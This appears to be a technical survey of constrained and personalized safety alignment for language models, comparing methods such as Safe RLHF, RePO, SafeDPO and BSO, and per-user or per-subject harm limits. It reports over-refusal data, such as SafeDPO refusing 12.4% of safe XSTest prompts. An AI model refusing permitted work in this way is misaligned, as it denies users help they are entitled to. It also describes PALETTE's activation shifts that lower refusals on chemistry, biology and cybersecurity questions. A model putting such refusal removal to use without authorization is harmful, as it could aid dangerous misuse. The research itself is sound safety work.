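Reward and harm models from the Safe RLHF project scored replies to 1,024 prompts. By those scores, LARA with best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the language model. Safe RLHF, which does retrain it, did better. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies, changing the multiplier barely affected the best-of-20 results, even when it was set to zero.

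Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. A judge that mixes the two qualities could easily miss a trade-off between them. But the scoring models come from the same line of research and similar data as the models that LARA optimizes, so they may reward differences that an outside reader wouldn't notice. Human ratings could decide between these explanations, but the experiments didn't include any.

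Chittepu and colleagues describe the safety guarantee as a soft constraint on expected harm. It is exact only for π_λ, the distribution over complete replies. They also treat it as exact for best-of-N, but picking the highest-scoring of 20 replies only approximates drawing a reply from π_λ. For methods that score one token at a time, they call LARA a heuristic, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every way the reply could continue. On Llama, all the token-level methods they tested were less helpful than the reference model, as measured by the scoring models.

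The error in the estimated multiplier also has a proven bound, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Suppose rewards and harm scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers multipliers up to 1. With 20 replies per prompt, the bound allows average harm to be off by more than 300, even though the largest possible error is 2. The evidence that 20 replies are enough comes from the experiments.

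The calibration replies come from the reference model, so a developer could reuse them and their harm scores for every user and recompute only the personal rewards. A user's favorite replies may be rare, though, and the calibration sample could miss them. If the reference model gives the reckless reply 5% of the time, 20 samples will miss it in 36% of cases. This matters less for best-of-20, which can only return a reply it sampled. But a model trained with the same multiplier could learn to give such a reply often, and its average harm could then exceed the cap.

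### Training fewer models

Safe RLHF trains three models: a reward model, a harm model and the language model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) reduce this to two in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO). Like the method of Li and colleagues, DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons and leaves the reward implicit in the model's probabilities.

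First, they use DPO to train a model π_r on helpfulness comparisons alone. For a given λ, let π be the best model for r − λc. Combining the solution formulas for the two models gives

c(x,y) = (β/λ) · log(π_r(y|x)/π(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The harm of a reply corresponds to how much less likely π makes it than π_r does. In the painkiller example with λ = 1, the reckless reply falls from 42% under π_r to 3% under π, while the careful reply rises from 29% to 49%. The logarithm of π_r/π differs by 3 between the two replies, which equals the gap between their harm scores. Du and colleagues train π so that the harm scores implied by these ratios predict which reply annotators ranked as more harmful. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels in every comparison.

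Comparisons show only relative harm, so they can't show whether average harm is above the cap. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, people label samples of the model's replies as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm uses these labels to adjust λ. Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the objective and the excess over the cap both shrink as the numbers of rounds, labels and comparisons grow, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant replies. But the error bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-reply pairs, which is enormous for text.

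Collecting new labels in every round is expensive, so the main version in the experiments uses a fixed penalty, with the multiplier set to values from 1 to 4. A second version starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusts the multiplier for 20 steps, which takes less than an hour. It measures average harm with a harm model from the Safe RLHF project, so the saving depends on someone else having already trained one.

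On a test set from the Safe RLHF project, the final Safe RLHF model scored better than both versions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions scored better than all the other methods tested. Du and colleagues regard the weaker result on the Safe RLHF test set as a trade-off for lower memory use, since most of their experiments ran on a single GPU.

The version with an adjustable multiplier was extremely sensitive to the cap. When the cap rose from 1.4 to 1.6, one of the average scores for harmlessness and helpfulness changed by 8 points and the other by 14. Most of the 14-point change came from small steps, including almost 6 points between caps of 1.495 and 1.5. The published table may have its labels mixed up, because the scores at the chosen cap of 1.495 are worse on both measures than those for a fixed weight of 3, contrary to the main results.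 Either way, changes this large are a problem, because a cap is meant to be something the developer can set directly, and one that needs tuning to the third decimal place is no easier to choose than a weight.

### Allowing for uncertainty and rare harms

A model that meets the cap on a sample of replies may still exceed it overall. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest under a stricter constraint:

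average harm + K·(standard deviation of harm) ≤ τ.

The factor K is larger when the batches are small or the final test has few prompts. In the painkiller example, with a cap of zero, K = 0.5 reduces the reckless reply from 33% to 15%. As the samples grow, K shrinks toward zero and the reckless reply returns to 33%, because the extra margin covers uncertainty about average harm and doesn't target individual harmful replies.

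After training, the model answers the prompts that were set aside, and the method computes an upper confidence bound on its average harm:

sample average + t·(sample standard deviation)/√m.

Here m is the number of test replies, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen error rate δ. The developer gets the model only if this bound is no higher than the cap. Otherwise, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the original model. With 4,000 replies, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is only about 0.1 above the sample average.

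The method can release a model whose true average harm exceeds the cap only if the upper bound falls below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that the prompts in use resemble the test prompts. Users who learn to phrase harmful requests differently would break the second assumption.

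To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on a small model with δ = 0.1. All 30 resulting models passed the final test and met the cap on a larger set of held-out data. This is consistent with a failure rate below 10%, but because the test rejected no models, the trials don't show how well it detects those that exceed the cap. In another experiment, run once for each cap, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met caps of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met caps of −9 and −12. The harm model was trained without the safe and unsafe labels, so the guarantee applies to a score whose zero doesn't separate safe replies from unsafe ones.

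HC-RLHF didn't make the model less helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged its replies more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. A stricter constraint can't raise the best possible value of the training objective, so the extra helpfulness probably comes from differences between the two training runs.

A model can cause rare, severe harms even when its average harm is confidently estimated to be low. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this in their work on LARA and point to RAD, a method some of them presented in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026). RAD replaces the cap on the average with a stochastic dominance constraint, which compares whole distributions of harm scores. In the basic form of dominance, the model's chance of exceeding any given harm score must be no higher than under a benchmark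 distribution.

If the reference model were the benchmark in the painkiller example, the reckless reply could never become more likely than its original 5%, however harmless the other replies were. Such a condition also limits the average and every weighted average that gives more weight to the worst replies. However, it requires reliable harm scores across the whole range, including for severe harms that are rare in the data, while a cap on the average requires only an accurate mean.

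## The case for vetoing each harmful response

Under both a fixed penalty and a harm cap, a high enough reward can outweigh harm. If the man with back pain likes the reckless reply enough, the model gives it to him. The case for a veto is that reward should never offset harm. The reward measures which replies a user picks, so a high score for the reckless reply means only that he would like to read it, which doesn't make up for an overdose. The harm may also fall on someone else, as when a user asks for a neighbor's private details. On this view, a user's preferences should affect only the choice among acceptable replies, not which replies are acceptable.

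### Why the size of the reward stops mattering

The best model under a veto is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_u(x,y)/β) / Z_s(x) if c(x,y) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise,

where Z_s(x) adds up the numerator over the harmless replies only. To derive this, delete the harmful replies from the reference model and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. For any model that never gives a harmful reply, the KL divergence from the original reference model equals the divergence from this trimmed one plus log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of a harmless reply. Training can't change p. A veto therefore amounts to ordinary RLHF that starts from the trimmed reference model, and the usual solution formula applies.

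Under a veto, the rewards of harmful replies don't affect the final probabilities. In the painkiller example, the careful and curt replies have probabilities of 51% and 49% whether the man's reward for the reckless reply is 3 or 300. Under a fixed penalty with λ = 1, raising that reward from 3 to 6 brings the reckless reply's probability from 3% back up to 42%.

A large enough penalty can come close to a veto, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, work out how large it must be. They subtract the same constant C from the reward of every harmful reply, however harmful it is. If the reference model gives a harmless reply with probability at least δ, the total probability of harmful replies is at most ε once

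C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β·log((1 − δ)/δ) + β·log((1 − ε)/ε).

In the painkiller example, a C of about 7 keeps the reckless reply below 0.1%. If the man's rewards were doubled, the formula would give a C of about 10. As with the weight of a fixed penalty, a finite C is sure to work for every user only if all personal rewards stay within a common range. An exact veto is the limit as C goes to infinity.

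### Safe replies that pay for harmful ones

A model's average harm score can meet a safety cap even when many of its replies are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this problem "safety compensation" and illustrates it with replies to two prompts, one with a harm score of −10 and the other with +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a cap of zero even though the second reply is harmful.

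The same paper shows this happening in training. The researchers picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score was already below zero, even though nearly half of its replies were harmful. Safe RLHF, which caps the average score, did not make the model safer on these prompts. In further runs, about a third of the replies in each batch were still harmful near the end of training.

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sets negative harm scores to zero before averaging and requires

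E[max(0, c(x,y))] = 0.

RePO averages numbers that are never negative, so the average is zero only if every number is zero, and a single harmful reply breaks the constraint. The rectified penalty of Pandit and colleagues instead averages the scores before taking the maximum. For scores of −10 and +5, their penalty with a cap of zero is zero, while RePO's average is 2.5.

In each training step, RePO separates the replies by the sign of their harm scores. It scores harmless replies by reward alone and harmful ones by (reward − λ·harm)/(1 + λ), the formula Safe RLHF uses for all replies. The weight λ rises as long as any replies are harmful, and it never falls. Because harmless replies count as zero harm, no model can have an average harm strictly below zero. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers doesn't apply.

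The results for two small models are as follows. The harm model scored replies to test prompts from the Safe RLHF project's data, and GPT-4o judged replies to a partly different set of prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Average harm | Safe (harm model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
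| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

On Llama, Safe RLHF brought the average harm score far below zero but still left 23% of replies harmful. RePO left 9% harmful and slightly raised the average helpfulness reward, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

The comparison is imperfect. The two methods used different learning rates on Llama, and the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was a model released by Dai and colleagues. The harm model that graded the replies had also supplied the harm scores in training, which probably makes both methods look better than they are. GPT-4o's figures are lower, but its prompts included many requests for hate speech and dangerous physical advice, so some of the drop may come from harder prompts.

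RePO makes harmful replies rarer but doesn't rule them out. Its weight is capped at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama, and harmful replies still earn reward. In the painkiller example, a weight of 15 practically eliminates the reckless reply when the harm model scores it +2. But if the harm model scored it only +0.1, its probability would still be 14%.

### Llama 2 and strict priorities

Meta had already used something like a veto in its open model Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). It trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1. A reply got its safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to provoke unsafe replies or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it got its helpfulness score. Meta then rescaled these scores and subtracted a KL penalty.

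If a personal reward replaced the helpfulness score, the man's liking for the reckless reply would stop counting once its safety score fell below 0.15. The reply would still have some probability, because its score would be low but finite. On an untagged prompt, it could outscore a safe reply that he dislikes, for example if the reckless reply had a safety score of 0.10 and the safe one had a personal reward of 0.05. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe replies, though 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe.

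Lexicographic reinforcement learning gives safety strict priority. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that optimize one objective first and use the next only to choose among the policies that do best on the first.

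The effect on personal rewards depends on how the developer defines the first objective. If the objective is to minimize the average harm score, the user's tastes have little effect. For example, if the careful reply scored −1.1 instead of −1, the model would never give the curt reply, although both are harmless. If the objective is to minimize the probability of a harmful reply, all harmless replies tie, and the choice among them depends on the personal reward and KL penalty. The ideal solution is then exactly the veto formula. In practice, the algorithms allow some slack on the first objective and neural networks only approximate the solution, so a trained model would still occasionally give harmful replies.

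A single reward can also rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) does this for the final answers of reasoning models. But how rare unsafe answers become depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β, not just on the ranking, and adding a personal reward could close that gap.

### Editing the comparisons

The method of Kim and colleagues, also called SafeDPO, puts the veto into the training data. It starts with comparisons in which people picked the more helpful of two replies, plus a label for each reply as safe or unsafe. It then edits them:

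- If the preferred reply is safe, the comparison stays as it is.
- If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both replies are unsafe, the method discards the comparison.

Direct preference optimization then trains the language model on the edited data, with no separate reward model or harm model. If the man preferred the reckless reply to the careful one, the edit reverses that comparison. It keeps his preference for the curt reply over the careful one, so the model can still learn his taste for bluntness.

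In the edited data, a safe reply always beats an unsafe one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 100% only when the gap in reward is infinite, so the ideal model gives unsafe replies zero probability. Real training stops long before it reaches that ideal. To speed it up, Kim and colleagues require safe replies to lead unsafe ones by an extra margin, set to 10 for their main results. They prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal solution, but a margin of 50 made the model less helpful in practice.

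After SafeDPO training on about 27,000 comparisons, a harm model scored 97% of a version of Alpaca-7B's replies as harmless. Training only on the comparisons with a safe winner, without swapping any, gave 50.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from teaching the model that unsafe replies lose, rather than from removing the examples where they win. Human annotators rated 94% of SafeDPO's replies safe, about the same as the 93% for Safe RLHF. The annotators found about half of each model's replies helpful, compared with 87% for the model before this training, which often answered dangerous questions directly.

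Kim and colleagues found safety compensation again when they scored the replies with an earlier pair of models from the Safe RLHF project. Safe RLHF's replies had a lower average harm score than SafeDPO's (−11.8 compared with −7.7), but a smaller share of them were harmless (91% compared with 96%). The same scorers also rated Safe RLHF far more helpful, but this advantage disappeared when independent judges rated the replies. Kim and colleagues explain that the scorers were almost identical to the ones Safe RLHF had optimized against. The same caution applies to RePO's 96%.

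A developer could personalize SafeDPO by using shared safety labels to edit each user's comparisons, but those comparisons may not include any unsafe replies. The developer would then have to add safety comparisons from other people, and the model would have to apply what it learned from them to this user. Kim and colleagues trained on pooled preferences, so they didn't test this.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive a family of training losses that includes SafeDPO's as a special case. They start from the penalty C for harmful replies. Under the best model for that penalty, the odds of reply a against reply b are

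π(a|x)/π(b|x) = π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β) · exp(−C·(s_a − s_b)/β),

where s is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. In the painkiller example, the reference model's odds of the reckless reply against the careful one are 1 to 14. The man's reward multiplies these odds by 20, and a penalty of C = 7 divides them by about 1,100. The odds become very small but not zero.

A very large C would fix this in theory, but it makes training numerically unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore swap and discard comparisons as SafeDPO does, and train with a moderate C. They tested eight values from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters. A value of 30 worked best, and results got worse from 40 upward. BSO scored higher than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and the share of harmless replies, both on this model and on one with 3 billion parameters. The scoring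 models again came from the Safe RLHF project. In practice, BSO, like SafeDPO, makes harmful replies rarer but does not eliminate them.

PreSA, a method for robots and vehicles in simulators, shows how a veto can turn back into a cap. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train it on people's preferences between short stretches of behavior and on labels that mark each stretch as safe or unsafe. A formula turns the policy's probability for a stretch, relative to a reference policy, into a predicted safety label. They define an acceptable policy as one that predicts every label correctly with probability at least δ, but the training objective requires this only on average and enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier. Correct predictions for some stretches can therefore make up for wrong ones elsewhere, which is another form of safety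 compensation.

Even the stricter definition wouldn't be a veto, because a δ below 1 still allows unsafe behavior. In two driving tasks with human feedback, people judged 85% of PreSA's behavior safe, compared with 63% for a version of Safe RLHF. PreSA exceeded the cost limit on three of 17 representative tasks with simulated feedback.

### Filtering finished replies

A developer who wants harmful replies to have a probability of exactly zero can check each reply after the model writes it. The system draws a reply from the model trained on the user's reward and, if its harm score is above zero, discards it and draws again. This reproduces the veto formula exactly if the model matches the usual RLHF solution, because discarding the harmful replies leaves the others in the same proportions.

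A larger reward for a harmful reply means the system must draw more drafts, on average, to find an acceptable one. The man's model gives the reckless reply 42% of the time, so the system needs 1.7 draws on average. If his reward for that reply were 10 instead of 3, the system would need about 800. With a limit of 20 draws, it would nearly always reach the limit and have to use a standard reply. Training with SafeDPO or RePO first would make harmful drafts rarer, and the filter could catch those that remain.

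### Refusals and degrees of harm

The veto formula has no solution when every possible reply to a prompt is harmful. Kim and colleagues assume that the reference model always has at least a small probability of giving a harmless reply. They consider this assumption mild because a safe refusal can always be one of the options. But that holds only if the harm model classifies refusals as harmless. Suppose the man writes that he has already taken twice the dose and feels ill. Refusing to discuss medication could then be harmful, and a sensible annotator might label it so. The developer would need a fallback that is acceptable for any prompt, such as directions to emergency help.

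The model also has to produce harmless replies often enough to learn from them. If only one reply in 1,000 is harmless, almost every reply in a batch is vetoed, and the model learns nothing about how to improve. A graded harm score can still distinguish bad replies from worse ones. SafeDPO and BSO lose this information when they discard pairs of unsafe replies. Nguyen and colleagues argue that nothing useful is lost, because the ideal model gives both replies almost no probability. That is true of the finished model, but harmful replies are still frequent early in training. More than half of Alpaca's replies were harmful at the start.

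RePO avoids the problem by penalizing harmful replies in proportion to their scores and ignoring differences among harmless ones. But these penalties are only as reliable as the scores, and Ji and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which reply was more harmful. A veto treats all harmful replies alike, which removes some guidance from training, but much of that guidance is noise because the scores are unreliable.

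There is better evidence that vetoes cause unnecessary refusals. Kim and colleagues used XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. All of SafeDPO's replies to the unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's.

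Kim and colleagues see this as a structural trade-off in which a model that must exclude every unsafe reply becomes cautious about anything that resembles one. But the veto formula keeps the harmless replies in the same proportions as before, so a good answer about the game should be as likely relative to a refusal as it was without the veto. The extra refusals must come from how the model learns, perhaps because it associates certain words with danger. The margin of 10 may also contribute, since it strengthens every update against unsafe replies. Better labels for borderline prompts might therefore reduce the refusals without weakening the veto. A personal reward might also help, since users tend to dislike refusals, but it would equally favor harmful answers that the harm model misses.

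### Errors in the harm model

A veto guarantees only that the harm model classifies every reply as harmless. One such model, trained on Llama-3.2-3B for RePO, labeled 86% of test replies correctly. If the model classifies a harmful reply as harmless, that reply still receives its full reward.

Suppose the reckless reply can be worded in many ways and the harm model misses one in ten of them. The reference model produces a missed wording 0.5% of the time. The veto removes the wordings the harm model catches, but the man's reward raises the missed ones to 7% of his replies. If his reward for them were 6 instead of 3, they would make up 59%. The size of the reward therefore matters again, because the veto doesn't stop it from making the missed wordings more likely.

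A fixed penalty can restrain some of the harmful replies that a veto misses, so a developer can combine the two by vetoing every reply that scores above zero and mildly penalizing the rest, although this makes replies blander. Another option is to lower the veto threshold from zero to, for example, −0.5. The careful and curt replies, which score −1, would still pass, and so would any harmful wording that scores below −0.5. The stricter veto would also reject harmless replies that score between −0.5 and zero, and a model trained with it would probably refuse more safe questions.

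## Whether everyone should have the same harm limit

The examples so far apply the same harm model and threshold to every user. Some researchers defend this. Others want limits to depend on a user's age, history, culture or job, and several have built systems that work this way.

### Changing the scores or changing the threshold

"Personalized safety" can refer to two changes. A developer can change what counts as harm for a user, replacing the shared harm model c with a personal one, c_u. Or the developer can keep the shared scores and change how much harm to allow, replacing the shared threshold τ with a personal one, τ_u. With both changes, the veto accepts a reply if c_u(x,y) ≤ τ_u.

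Changing a user's harm scores has the same effect as changing their threshold only when every score moves by the same amount. Lowering all the scores by 1, for example, allows the same replies as raising the threshold by 1. But a personal threshold can't change which of two replies counts as more harmful. Suppose one user can't bear descriptions of needles, and another avoids any mention of alcohol for religious reasons. If the shared model scores needles at 0.2 and alcohol at 0.4, every threshold that blocks needles also blocks alcohol. The first user then loses stories set in bars for no reason, and only changing the scores can prevent this.

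The same problem arises with medical facts. Suppose the painkiller is paracetamol and a second user, who has liver disease, asks whether he can double the dose. The careful and curt replies both tell him to keep to the dose on the packet, but even that may be too high for him, so either reply could hurt him. Both score −1. A threshold below −1 would block them, but also a harmless reply with the same score, such as advice to ask his doctor before taking any more. A personal harm model can raise the scores of the two dangerous replies without changing the score of the harmless one.

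A separate threshold for each category of harm is a compromise between the two. It would solve the problem of needles and alcohol if each had its own category, but it wouldn't help the man with liver disease unless someone had created a category for him.

### A common limit, personal limits or a common floor

A common limit is easiest to justify for harm to other people, because users can accept risks only for themselves. A malicious user would also choose the loosest limit available. Cai and colleagues, like Gârbacea, want personalization to stay within shared safety constraints. They suggest adding global constraints while training the reward models, or combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. They tried neither approach in their experiments, which measured only how well reward models predict users' choices.

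Their results do support another argument for a common limit: pooled labels are more reliable than one person's. On PRISM, their method predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the tenth of users it served worst, which is below chance. Some of these low scores are bad luck, because each user was tested on only about three dialogues. Still, a harm limit learned from so little data would often be wrong, and the user might not notice until they received a harmful reply.

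But pooling also introduces bias. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, object that most alignment data comes from a small number of crowdworkers, mainly in the US, who follow a company's guidelines. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and regard it as implicit personalization to people users never chose. Consistent labels from such workers don't show that people elsewhere would set the same harm limit.

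Supporters of personal limits point to people whom a common limit serves badly. A game developer needs violent dialogue, and a harassment trainer has to discuss discriminatory language. A vaccine researcher may have a legitimate question about a virus sample that would be alarming from a layperson. Other users, such as children or people with a history of self-harm, need more protection than the common limit gives them. The man with back pain has no such claim to a personal limit, because he merely likes the reckless reply.

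Kirk and colleagues propose a compromise with three tiers. The first holds restrictions set at the national or supranational level, which nobody can change. The second holds whatever the provider chooses to restrict or require, and the third holds each user's own requirements, which apply within the bounds of the other two. They don't commit to a technical design, but with vetoes a developer could give each tier its own harm model and accept a reply only if

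max(c₁(x,y), c₂(x,y), c_u(x,y)) ≤ 0.

The maximum is above zero if any of the three scores is, so a user's harm model can forbid more replies but can never permit one that a higher tier forbids. This protects the minimum of safety that everyone gets, even if the user's model is badly wrong or the user is malicious. It also means that the game developer can't use the third tier to allow violent dialogue if the provider has banned it in the second, because the provider would have to relax its own rule.

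Kirk and colleagues argue that personalization has benefits such as usefulness and autonomy, meaning a user's control over how the model behaves. They weigh these against risks such as dependence on the model, profiling, and the reinforcement of a user's biases, which could polarize society. A harm model that scores one reply at a time would miss much of this, whether users share one limit or each have their own. A thousand replies that each flatter a user's politics could make him more extreme even though none of them scores above zero.

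### Stricter limits for films and games

The clearest example of a personal harm model with a common threshold is a system for recommending films and games. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, define 20 sensitivities for films, such as an aversion to gore. They start from a public guide that rates each film from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) on five kinds of content, including violence, sex and frightening scenes. Each sensitivity has a set of weights wᵢ on these ratings sᵢ, and the risk of a film for a user with that sensitivity is

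Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / (3·Σ wᵢ),

which lies between 0 and 1. Take a film with severe violence and mildly frightening scenes. If the sensitivity to gore puts three quarters of its weight on violence and one quarter on frightening scenes (invented numbers), the risk is (0.75·3 + 0.25·1)/3, or about 0.83. For someone who only wants to avoid sex scenes, the same film has a risk of zero. Specific triggers, such as the death of an animal, raise the risk straight to 1 for users who want to avoid them. A recommendation breaks the limit if its risk is at least 0.66, whoever the user is.

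A language model infers the user's sensitivity from the conversation. Hao and colleagues first train the recommender on example lists with the unsafe films removed. They then train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards relevant recommendations and subtracts a fixed penalty for unsafe ones, with a larger penalty near the top of the list. In this report's terms, this is a fixed penalty applied to a harm score that varies by user.

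Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the share of its top five films that broke the user's limit from 21.8% to 2.2% after the first stage and 1.2% after the second. For GPT-5.2, which had no special training for the task, the share was 35.1%. GPT-5.2 was somewhat better at finding films that people had recommended, with 13.8% of them in its top ten compared with 11.1% for the trained Llama model.

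Human checks gave mixed support to the harm scores. Annotators found violations in about 0.4% of the recommendations from two other trained models. But in a sample of 50 test cases, they judged that the reference recommendations left after filtering respected the user's limit only 74% of the time. The filter had already passed those films, so the scores probably miss many violations.

The common threshold causes a separate problem for games. A game has a risk of zero unless its official content labels match the user's sensitivity. If they match, the risk depends only on the age rating: 0.6 for Teen, 0.8 for Mature and 1 for Adults Only. With a threshold of 0.66, a Teen game can never exceed anyone's limit. A parent who asks for something suitable for a small child could get a Teen game with violence, and the system would count it as safe. Even with personal scores, the threshold therefore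 still needs to be checked for each group of users.

### Personal boundaries for images

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) set individual content boundaries for 1,000 simulated users in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They gave each user attributes such as age, religion and mental health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which categories of content that user would ban or allow. Seven categories, including violence and sexuality, could vary between users. The training data consists of pairs of images, one harmful and one a safe version of the same idea. When the prompt asks for harmful content, the safe image is labeled as preferred if the user bans that category, and the harmful image if the user allows it. A small added network uses a description of the user to adjust the image model.

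This design makes the boundary part of the preferences and has no separate harm model, so a developer couldn't tighten the boundary and keep the preferences without retraining.

Lei and colleagues tested five profiles, from permissive to strict. On prompts from their own dataset, classifiers flagged these shares of the images made with SDXL, an open image model:

| Model | Flagged as inappropriate |
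|---|---|
| SDXL without safety training | 58.0% |
| SDXL with an existing safety method, the same for all users | 46.5% |
| Personalized, most permissive profile | 39.0% |
| Personalized, strictest profile | 9.6% |

The profiles differ in how much they tighten the original limits, and none of them loosens those limits overall. Lei and colleagues describe the permissive profile as relaxing overcautious limits, and it improved the measured visual quality, but its images were flagged less often than those of the original model and the standard safety method.

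Following an individual user's boundaries proved harder than reducing harmful content in general. GPT-4.1-mini classified 68% of the images as respecting the user's boundaries, compared with 57% for the best method that put the user's limits into the prompt. For simulated users who weren't in the training data, the figure was 65%.

How the system learns the limits also matters. On an older image model, a version that used only the user's demographic attributes reduced the flagged share from 78.5% to 51.2%. Using only the explicit lists of banned and allowed categories reduced it to 29.4%, and using both reduced it to 26.6%. Demographics probably help less with real people, because GPT-4.1-mini had invented these users' preferences from their demographics. Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems let users state their limits, since inferring them risks stereotyping.

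They also call for a "Universal Safety Floor" for objectively harmful content such as child sexual abuse material. They left illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content out of personalization on the grounds that these need suppressing for everyone. Few people would object to a worldwide ban on child sexual abuse material, but many would object to one on political images, and what is illegal depends on the country. People would therefore still disagree about what a common floor should cover.

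### Looser limits by written permission

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) also relaxes the usual limits for users with a professional reason. It uses written descriptions of what a model may and may not say. A game company's description might allow scenes with blood and dead bodies but forbid severed limbs. A safety expert at the company submits the description, the provider reviews it, and the company's users get a version of the model that follows it. Users can't edit the description, which is meant to stop malicious users from writing their own.

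To train the model, Zhang and colleagues generate several replies to each prompt and give each one an error score. A reply gets a small error for each allowed kind of risk it contains, a large error for each forbidden kind, and a medium error if it doesn't answer the question. An answer containing only one allowed risk therefore scores better than a refusal, which scores better than an answer containing a forbidden risk. The harm scores themselves depend on the description of which risks are allowed, so violence gets the large error under one description and the small error under another.

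They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,200 prompts, with descriptions that allowed different kinds of risk. Their main score is the average helpfulness of the replies, from 0 to 1, counted as positive if a reply follows the description and negative if it doesn't. Training raised this score from 0.182 to 0.408. The share of replies that were helpful and allowed rose from 23.7% to 52.0%, but the share that were helpful but forbidden also rose, from 2.0% to 5.2%. When the descriptions covered kinds of risk absent from training, the share of helpful but forbidden replies rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

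The combined score may make this look better than it is, because one helpful allowed reply cancels out one equally helpful forbidden reply, which is another case of safety compensation. Going by the numbers of replies alone, the trained model is worse than the untrained one if a forbidden reply does more than about nine times as much harm as an allowed reply does good. That could easily be true of instructions for a weapon, though not of a severed limb in a video game. When the trained model checked its own replies and replaced forbidden ones with refusals, the forbidden share fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, but the allowed share also fell, to 45.5%.

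In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) relax a model's refusals one subject at a time. They compare the model's internal activations on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and look for a direction that separates the two. Shifting the activations along that direction makes the model refuse less. They then train a small adapter to make this shift for prompts in the permitted subject and to reproduce the original activations for all others. The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers and can add several together for a user with several permissions.

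Tan and colleagues started from the same Llama model as Zhang and colleagues. Its refusal rates for expert-level questions on three dangerous subjects, and for general harmful requests, were as follows:

| Permitted subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
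| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Each permission led the model to answer questions in the intended subject, but some also reduced refusals in other subjects. Permission for chemistry cut refusals in biology by 18 percentage points, and permission for cybersecurity cut refusals of general harmful requests by 14. This effect was much larger with an earlier method, where biology refusals fell to 46.1% when chemistry was permitted. The refusal rates also overstate how much the model helped with forbidden subjects, since on average it answered 7% of those questions correctly, compared with 54% in permitted subjects.

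Tan and colleagues assume that someone has already verified the user's permission, and call authorization an open question. Authorization is probably the hardest part, because an adapter that unlocks chemistry content works equally well for a chemist and for someone who has stolen a chemist's password.

### Whether evidence for stricter limits supports looser ones

It is technically possible for the same method to tighten or loosen a model's limits. In one test, Tan and colleagues used some of the written descriptions by Zhang and colleagues, including one for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that forbids content about pork and alcohol. An older Llama model handled 34.5% of the publisher's forbidden requests correctly before adaptation and 86.2% afterwards, and it still answered all the allowed ones. For the game developer, correct handling of allowed requests rose from 46% to 88%,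 while correct handling of forbidden ones fell from 97.9% to 95.8%.

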